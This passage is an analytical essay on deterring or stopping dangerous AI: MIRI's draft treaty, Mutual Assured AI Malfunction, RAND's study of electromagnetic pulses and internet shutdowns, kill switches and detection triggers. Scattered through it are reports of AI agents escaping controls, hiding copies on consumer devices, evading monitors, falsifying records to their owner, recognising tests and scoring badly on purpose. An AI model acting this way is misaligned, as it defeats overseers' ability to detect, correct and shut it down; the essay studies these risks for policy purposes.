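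The treaty calls the use of force a "Protective Action". An earlier version of these rules, *Article XII: Protective Actions*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A member may act if it has credible evidence that a country or group is violating the treaty's limits by developing superintelligence, or is about to. The target need not have signed the treaty. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware.

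The article also limits what the attackers may do. They must minimize harm to civilians where practical, and they may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. They must publish a statement that identifies the targets and says what would make them stop, and they must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

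In 2023 Yudkowsky had written only that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The draft's stated reasons for its restrictions are that such actions do harm and tend to escalate. The public statement especially helps prevent escalation, because without it a country that sees missiles coming may think that a general war has begun. The ban on overthrowing governments also helps, because leaders who expect to lose power anyway have less to lose by retaliating.

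MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also presents the treaty as a way to avoid war. It argues that countries that understood the danger might attack a rival's AI project with or without a treaty. Inspections and a process for settling disputes would give them something else to try first. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the treaty to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

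The restrictions have gaps. The country that wants to attack judges the evidence itself, and it can skip the peaceful steps by declaring an emergency. The Council's review comes too late to prevent a mistake. Because the Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The article does not mention nuclear weapons, although it would be hard to call a nuclear attack on a data centre proportionate. The largest gap is that a country outside the treaty has not promised not to retaliate, so the danger that VICE described in 2023 remains. The book's website accepts this danger and says that saving humanity would justify a limited attack, and even a war if the other country escalated.

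Some advocates of deterrence prefer to rely on sabotage between rival states, without a treaty.

### *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguished his proposal from attacks by individuals. He argued that lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable. People know they can pay their taxes and not go to prison. In the same way, a government or company that did not try to build a superintelligence would have nothing to fear from the treaty.

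He also argued that individual violence would not work, so the question of whether an emergency could excuse it doesn't arise. AI companies buy all the chips that Nvidia can make. If somebody destroyed one company, others would buy its share of the chips, and if one researcher died, another would make the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Preventing that would take a ban that applied everywhere, which only governments can enforce.

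Some readers doubted that force by governments is so different. One replied that governments can be capricious too, and that Parliament justified using force in the English Civil War by citing the norms the king had broken rather than its own standing as part of the state. Another, who had reviewed studies of protest movements, was 80 percent confident that violent protests probably don't work. A third doubted the studies, partly because few academics would want to publish the opposite result. Yudkowsky's argument about chips and replaceable researchers does not depend on those studies. It is a strong argument against attacking individual people and companies, but it also implies that a government could achieve little by bombing one foreign data centre while its own companies carried on.

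A doomsday device fails Yudkowsky's test of lawful force. A farmer in Peru could obey every rule about AI and still die because a laboratory on another continent broke one. Deterrence requires that people who comply are safe, but with a doomsday device they are safe only if everyone else complies too and the device never goes off by mistake.

The essay is stricter about weapons than the TIME article, which mentioned only an airstrike. Yudkowsky complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "nuking datacenters". He wrote that there was no reason to use nuclear weapons, because a conventional missile would be enough, and he called the taboo against using them first one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War. He also pointed out that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s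 and 1950s had thought necessary.

Yudkowsky remained willing to risk a nuclear war. In his example, North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds a secret data centre. The United States and China warn North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If North Korea refuses, they carry out the threat. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders probably know how that would end for them, but he thought the two countries should attack even if it might.

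## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: threatening sabotage instead of destruction

The draft treaty would have governments agree on limits before anyone used force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected governments to threaten force even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence. If all the powers know this, none of them can count on winning an AI race. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, though under MAIM each side risks losing an AI project rather than its population.

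### Why a state would sabotage a rival

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them. It might, for example, build missile defences that could neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals, just as an American promise would not reassure Russia. If the rivals waited until the AI was finished, they might no longer be able to do anything about it.

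The stage they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. A country that reached this stage might also lose control of its AI systems, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

Researchers disagree about how likely states are to act on such fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND working paper at the low end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and according to the paper, leaders might take a similar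 risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

Zvi Mowshowitz was also sceptical in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognize than a superintelligence. He worried that the threat of sabotage might be real but the other side would not believe it.

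### From spying to missiles

States would escalate in stages, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable at every step. Building the most advanced systems takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

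*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments should set out in advance the steps by which they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should also discuss which projects would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors, with help from AI, check what the data centres are being used for.

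A less obvious measure is for states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation. Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine also depended on both sides staying vulnerable. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their AI models against theft, so that terrorists cannot get them. A government would have to keep thieves out while leaving its rivals some way to do damage. That is possible, since a missile can destroy a building whose computers nobody can hack, but then only physical attack, the most dangerous kind of sabotage, would still work.

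Hendrycks and colleagues endorse some sabotage in some circumstances, though they hope that the threat will make it unnecessary. In answer to a question about attacks on data centres, they say that they are describing how states are likely to behave, not advocating attacks. But as Mowshowitz points out, they claim both that a crude form of MAIM will arise by default and that governments would be wise to build a better one. Their list of technical tasks includes preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that disrupting a rival's intelligence recursion "would clearly be warranted".

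### Whether the threat would stop anyone

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) score the outcomes of an AI race between two countries as supporters of racing see them. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

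MAIM is supposed to take away the 4, because the country that holds back can sabotage the one that races. But three RAND researchers objected that this might not be enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one that suffers an attack, since either way the programme is gone. On that view, a country that tries and fails still ends up with the 3 points it would have had by holding back. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, trying is worth

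*s* × 3 + (1 − *s*) × 4 = 4 − *s*

This is more than 3 unless sabotage always succeeds. The scores only rank the outcomes, but the result does not depend on the exact numbers. A country that loses nothing by failing may as well try, so deterring it requires some further penalty.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that each round of sabotage would be a warning of something worse. If it still pressed on, it would reveal its hostile intentions. They doubt that any state would do so, but think that even if one did, the threats could steer it away from the riskiest methods.

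This is a reasonable answer, but the most frightening of these consequences is a possible wider conflict. Although sabotage is mainly a form of denial, MAIM still relies partly on the fear of war.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, an attacker can expect retaliation and the victim usually knows who attacked, but neither is certain with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because rivals disrupt a threatening project before it succeeds, and the risk of disruption can deter those behind the project. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

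Sabotage can ruin a rival's training run even if the rival never learns who did it. But "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes early sabotage as a warning that the rival has crossed a line, and the warning works only if the rival knows who did it and why. If the rival's engineers think they have a software bug, they will fix it and carry on.

### Where the line is

Several critics complained that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is the intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on the conditions for deterrence, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those projections proved too optimistic.

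They also argue that a red line need not be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws similarly use words such as "reasonable" without defining them.

These examples are less helpful than they seem because everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could develop gradually inside a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering that an early stage of recursion may already have begun. A government would have to decide how much human involvement was too little, probably without knowing how much there was.

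Still, a vague line is less dangerous under MAIM than with Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, where the first disagreement about the code would have ended the world. A country that misjudges the line may lose some months of work, but it would learn more about where the line is.

In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that the ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. If she is right, successful sabotage has the side effect of prolonging this risky period.

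### Hidden projects and better methods

Rivals can sabotage an AI project only if they can find it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that the proposal understates this difficulty and that a sudden advance could catch other states unprepared. Mowshowitz noted that developers now use large, obvious data centres and make little effort to hide them, but could change both practices if they were willing to work less efficiently. The rewards for secretly breaking an agreement would be immense.

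Even a project that rivals can see becomes harder to stop over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to stop it permanently, because AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which rivals cannot halt by attacking data centres. As methods improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, they will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without a large data centre. Mowshowitz was more doubtful about sabotage, because developers presumably keep backups and he was not sure what a few months of delay would achieve.

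Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. They argue that rivals will build inspection systems only if they have a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. The delay could also give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that governments in such a standoff might train their AIs to prevail over powerful opponents, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power. They could not tell which effect would be larger.

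### How sabotage could lead to war

Covert sabotage and hacking, the lower steps of the ladder, may stop working. AI developers will probably improve their security as the stakes rise, and they may have large numbers of AI agents finding and fixing weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had very large effects. If only missiles were left, a government might destroy a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. The attack could lead to nuclear war.

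Mowshowitz thought that launching missiles at many data centres would probably cause a full-scale war. MAIM also works only if every important government understands it. If one does not realize how seriously its rivals take superintelligence, it may go ahead with a project it considers ordinary and regard their response as unprovoked aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go to war if it lost hope of catching up, and clear rules about sabotage would give it a less drastic option. They are right that MAIM should be compared with a race, not with a peaceful world. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks on each other's data centres and leave their own exposed, and either could create new reasons for suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compared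 the two situations and could not determine which carried the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### Coercion and restraint

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that sabotage is self-defence rather than aggression, because the coercion comes from the state trying to dominate everyone else. They expect governments to find sabotage more acceptable as they understand the danger better. Their answer is convincing if the target is in fact trying to dominate others. But the state that feels threatened decides whether it is, and may simply want to hold back a competitor. MIRI's draft treaty at least requires a hearing in most cases.

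Some researchers would prefer to make rivals less afraid of each other. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended making American AI infrastructure more resilient, so that the country could withstand the transition to AGI without trying to disrupt anyone else's AI development. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

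Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that rivals can never trust one another and not considering how a state might earn that trust. Earning it would be difficult, because a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer, and a future president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. But a rival already unsure whether superintelligence would bring dominance might need only partial reassurance.

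One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it detected that the United States had launched a first strike. As with Kahn's machine, nobody could decide to let the offence pass, but the destruction would fall on the country that had made the promise rather than on the world. A false trigger could still cripple the United States, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

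### Compared with a doomsday device

Under MAIM, as under Yudkowsky's proposal, officials decide on each attack and can ask for an inspection first, which answers Kahn's objection that nobody could intervene. But several governments would decide separately, and a mistake by any one of them could start a crisis.

The harm is also far smaller, and the mildest sabotage may only spoil a training run. The victim of a mistaken cyberattack can restore its backups and demand compensation, although backups also make justified sabotage less effective. Nobody can undo a mistaken missile strike that kills the people in the building, and a nuclear exchange may leave no government able to make amends.

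The threat of sabotage, like the threat of an airstrike, is believable without an automatic trigger because the attackers expect to survive and get what they want. But the target also expects to survive, so it has less reason to give in. A doomsday device threatens much more than is needed to deter a sane opponent who believes the threat. MAIM's threat is believable but may be too mild, and governments can strengthen it only by threatening more severe attacks, which become more dangerous and harder to believe when the target is a nuclear power.

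MAIM also leaves officials to decide which AI is dangerous enough to justify a response. Sabotage has to come before a superintelligence exists, so they would have to choose between acting on doubtful evidence and acting too late, as they would under a moratorium backed by nuclear threats.

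## RAND's study of disabling the world's electronics or internet

Governments would use treaties, sabotage and airstrikes to stop a superintelligence before anyone finished it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if a dangerous AI was already running on computers all over the world. Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, where Kahn worked when he invented the Doomsday Machine. He considered three drastic responses: damaging the world's electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He concluded that none was likely to work reliably.

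This is probably the closest any research institute has come to publicly studying how to disable the world's technology on purpose. The measures differ from a doomsday device because officials would choose them during a crisis, with no automatic trigger or prior threat. Vermeer also deliberately left out ways to "deter, coerce, or persuade" an AI.

### The scenario

Vermeer described his paper as preliminary. He used published technical work, not experiments of his own, to decide what would have to be true for each measure to succeed, and then asked how likely that was.

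He imagined an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and could keep running without human maintenance. He also assumed that the authorities had already established that it posed a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and to the US government. This assumption is generous because establishing the threat could be one of the hardest parts of a real crisis.

He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. This excluded simpler steps, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His doubts therefore apply to the most extreme measures and don't show that every attempt to stop a rogue AI would fail.

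### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can cause a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Few other weapons would let one country damage computers across the world so quickly.

Vermeer was unsure how many computers a pulse would destroy. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse's strength about tenfold, and concrete and masonry also weaken it. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive. Large data centres, the obvious targets, may be among the best-shielded buildings. He saw no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

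A pulse attack would also require many weapons. By his estimate, a single explosion would produce a pulse close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The United States would need far fewer if it aimed only at known data centres, but if officials knew where the AI was, they could probably cut off its electricity instead, which would be a better option.

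Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power grids may be damaged more than the computers inside a shielded building. Losing the grid could still hurt the AI, but it would also hurt people. Vermeer expected "massive collateral damage" and did not estimate the number of deaths. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University researcher who was one of the RAND paper's reviewers, wrote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

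Vermeer thinks a pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's plans than to humanity's ability to survive and fight back. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first, leaving people to fight it without much of their electricity, computing or communications.

They might also be fighting each other. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries, and Vermeer warned that without some communication beforehand this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Even friendly nuclear powers might retaliate. In 1995 a single scientific rocket from Norway alarmed Russian radar operators, and dozens of American warheads would be much harder to dismiss.

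### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself to new computers and coordinate the copies. But banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants depend on the internet too. Vermeer expected a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long.

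The internet's designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail, so it has no central off switch. Vermeer looked at three ways to shut it down without one.

The first is to disrupt routing, the system by which networks exchange information about where to send data. The US government would need to control nearly all the largest network companies at almost the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

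The US government has more influence over the internet's address directory, which turns the names of websites into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of the directory, and nine of them are based in the United States. But many other computers keep temporary copies, so it might take a day for most lookups to fail. The AI could also use the numbers directly. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember, so losing it could hurt people much more than the AI.

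The third way is to disconnect the equipment itself. There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones, as well as satellites and private lines. Vermeer thought disconnecting all of this in time would be physically impossible. Disabling the busiest sites would disrupt most traffic and slow the AI down, but probably wouldn't isolate it.

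Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running on the computers it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Gruetzemacher described how an AI might hide pieces of itself on ordinary consumer devices, along with a program that would restart it when it detected signs of services returning. By then, the AI would have learned from its first attempt. The surest protection would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubted that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

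Vermeer discussed nuclear retaliation only in connection with the pulse. An internet shutdown is less likely to provoke retaliation, because nobody would see missiles. But a government that suddenly lost its communications during a crisis might suspect an attack was coming, especially if it discovered the Americans were responsible.

### AI sent against the rogue AI

The third option does the least damage to infrastructure. Vermeer considered two kinds of program, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin", an idea he credited to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

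The vermin would have to change quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch for people to use afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter would have to be powerful enough to win and still obey people, and Vermeer suspected that it might not be able to do both. If developers knew how to control such a powerful AI, they might not have had a rogue one in the first place.

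The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thought this advantage might make up for the restrictions that kept the hunter under control. He considered AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. The tools could also get out of control. A foreign government that found an American program spreading through its computers might reasonably call it a cyberattack.

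Vermeer suggested that a government might use the measures in stages. It could use the AI tools first, restrict the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and keep the pulse as a last resort. He thought even this combination might not be enough. He recommended more research, planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing such an AI from getting loose.

### RAND's simulated crisis

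Vermeer assumed that officials knew they were facing a rogue AI, but in an exercise he helped to run, the players did not know this at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of this exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

The players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had hit other countries. Nobody could say who was behind it.

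Their advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Mobilizing against China while working closely with it would be very hard, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could make it much harder to respond correctly.

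The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are much milder than anything in Vermeer's paper. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown. The players wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of machines and infrastructure, and asked for a list of what to unplug first. Some wanted to encourage the public to destroy dangerous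 machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed.

About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, and the rest were current or former government officials. Their discussions can't predict what a real president would do, but the sessions show that people who know the subject can turn to an electromagnetic pulse within two hours when they have no better plan. They also show how much depends on a question that the organizers eventually answered for the players. In a real crisis, the answer might take longer than a week or be wrong.

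### Emergency shutdown plans in 2026

Interest in emergency shutdowns grew in 2026, partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and it says its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, Axios reported. President Trump said there would always be "something to stop them". But powerful AI systems run on many computers, so switching off one would not shut them down.

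A company also has to notice the problem. Axios described a test in which Anthropic ran AI monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they suggest that an AI trying to avoid detection could often succeed.

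Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. In the United States, by contrast, policymakers have proposed requiring such switches, and some proposals would let officials order their use. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the switches could do anything from turning off one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. Whoever gives the order must know where the incident started, what would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls the necessary equipment.

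Even shutting off the electricity to one American site could be difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and legally. If the companies involved did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. Running an AI takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue AI could run in a smaller building that is harder to find.

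Colgan and colleagues were mainly concerned with emergencies in which the world is not about to end and officials are less likely to ignore the law. In their scenario, a medium-sized company adapts an AI agent for cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false records. The developer of the underlying model can't turn the agent off. Cutting the electricity might stop it because it is in an identifiable place, but would probably fail against an agent that could move to other computers faster than officials could issue an order.

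Controls built into the chips would be more precise. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Hospitals and banks could then keep their ordinary computers while the AI lost its most powerful ones. Axios noted that existing versions of this technology would need to be much harder to bypass, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all the most advanced chips.

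*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for deciding when a loss of control had become an emergency. Gruetzemacher proposed matching the response to the danger, first isolating a system, then restricting networks, and finally shutting down power and production. The last stage would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

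### Whether announcing the measures would deter an AI

The United States could turn any of these measures into a threat much like the forum users' switches by announcing that it would use the measure if an AI tried to take over.

Vermeer's findings give the AI reason to doubt the threat. In the comparison *p* × *D* > *C*, *p* would be the chance that officials would use the measures multiplied by the chance that the measures would then succeed. If the AI put both at 20 percent, *p* would be only 4 percent. An announcement might persuade the AI that officials were serious, but it could not make a pulse penetrate a shielded building. The announcement would also give the AI a reason to make backups and protect its equipment.

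A 4 percent risk might still deter an AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity. It would be less likely to deter one that expected people to shut it down anyway. Officials might not know which kind of AI they faced, as the players in RAND's exercise found when the AI did not communicate with them.

Gruetzemacher was more optimistic about deterrence if countries prepared for the consequences. He argued that leaders may be unwilling to order a shutdown that would devastate their own population, so an AI might not believe the threat. Secure supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders less afraid to act and the threat more credible. Unlike Kahn's machine, this approach leaves the decision to people and reduces the harm it would cause. Preparation would also save lives in an ordinary disaster, so it would be worthwhile even if it never deterred an AI.

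Gruetzemacher offered no evidence that an AI would respond this way, and he acknowledged that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take significant risks. He thought automatic triggers were generally a bad idea for the most extreme measures because a false alarm would do so much harm. But he allowed for exceptions if an AI had left people unable to respond, and suggested that a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody could reach the people who controlled the infrastructure. He also mentioned HEMP and other nuclear weapons as possible ways to achieve the same result. These brief suggestions together come close to a Perimeter system for AI.

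Announcing a plan to use HEMP might help other governments understand why American missiles were in the air, but they would also learn that Washington was prepared to destroy their power grids over a danger they might not believe in. They could respond by putting their own nuclear forces on higher alert. Planning with other countries in advance, as Vermeer advises, would avoid much of this risk. It would also make less destructive measures possible, since each country could shut down the computers on its own territory.

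## What the trigger would have to detect, and when the threat costs more than it saves

In RAND's exercise, the organizers eventually told the players that they were facing a rogue AI. The designers of an automatic device would instead have to decide in advance which sensor readings indicate that somebody has built a dangerous AI, and the device would then act on their rule without human approval. They could base the rule on the computing power that goes into a system, what the system can do in tests, or the harm it causes.

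### A limit on computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Developers of the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies make, so governments can hope to find most of the chips. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. It recommends a low limit because one that is too high could be disastrous.

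A low limit on training compute is reasonable for a treaty, where setting it too low deprives people of some useful AI. A doomsday device with the same limit would kill everyone over a harmless system. It would already have gone off, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and DeepSeek's R1 took nearly as many. Both are ordinary models that anyone can download.

The designers could set the limit above every existing model, but as training methods improve, a dangerous system might take less computation than the limit to train. If methods became twice as efficient every year, for example, a run of 10²⁴ operations ten years from now would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research into better methods and letting its members change the limits.

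The treaty also relies heavily on people. Officials would check the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, partly to establish whether they are training a new AI or running an old one. A trigger that waited for inspectors' reports would no longer be automatic, and the inspectors could hesitate or lie.

### Testing what a system can do

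A rule based on capability comes closer to what people fear. Karnofsky, who wanted companies to tie expensive safeguards to such a rule, pointed out that easy tests are informative only while models fail them. An AI that can't answer questions about biological weapons is far from being able to guide an amateur through making one, but an AI that can answer them may or may not be close.

He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run and use for key decisions, such as having the AI guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. He expected them to be difficult and expensive. Even an AI that passed might lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. He thought developers should arguably then assume a strong possibility that the AI was dangerous and take precautions. A company can afford precautions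 based on that assumption, but the assumption is a much weaker reason to destroy the world.

The capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November announcement from METR. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's own researchers, who had to grade the tests, judged none of them useful. An automatic trigger could not do that grading.

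Suppose the designers set the limit at a time horizon of 100 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The overall trend barely changed. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, a model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that scored 100 hours might have a true horizon as low as 43 hours or as high as 230. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, so the error amounts to roughly five months of progress each way.

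Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A designer who set the limit at ten times the best current horizon would not know how large a margin in ability that left.

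Some models also recognize tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found strong signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* reports these figures. It is a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), who complained that Anthropic had barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Even a harmless AI would have a strong reason to score badly if it knew that a high score would set off a doomsday device, and its developers would have the same reason to help it.

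Outsiders would also need access to the developer's evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined, with Anthropic's cooperation, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen. A government hiding a project from a doomsday device would presumably cooperate less than Anthropic did.

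### Waiting for harmful behaviour

The designers could instead set the device to go off only after an AI did something plainly hostile, such as attacking computers it had no permission to enter. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had done this during tests.

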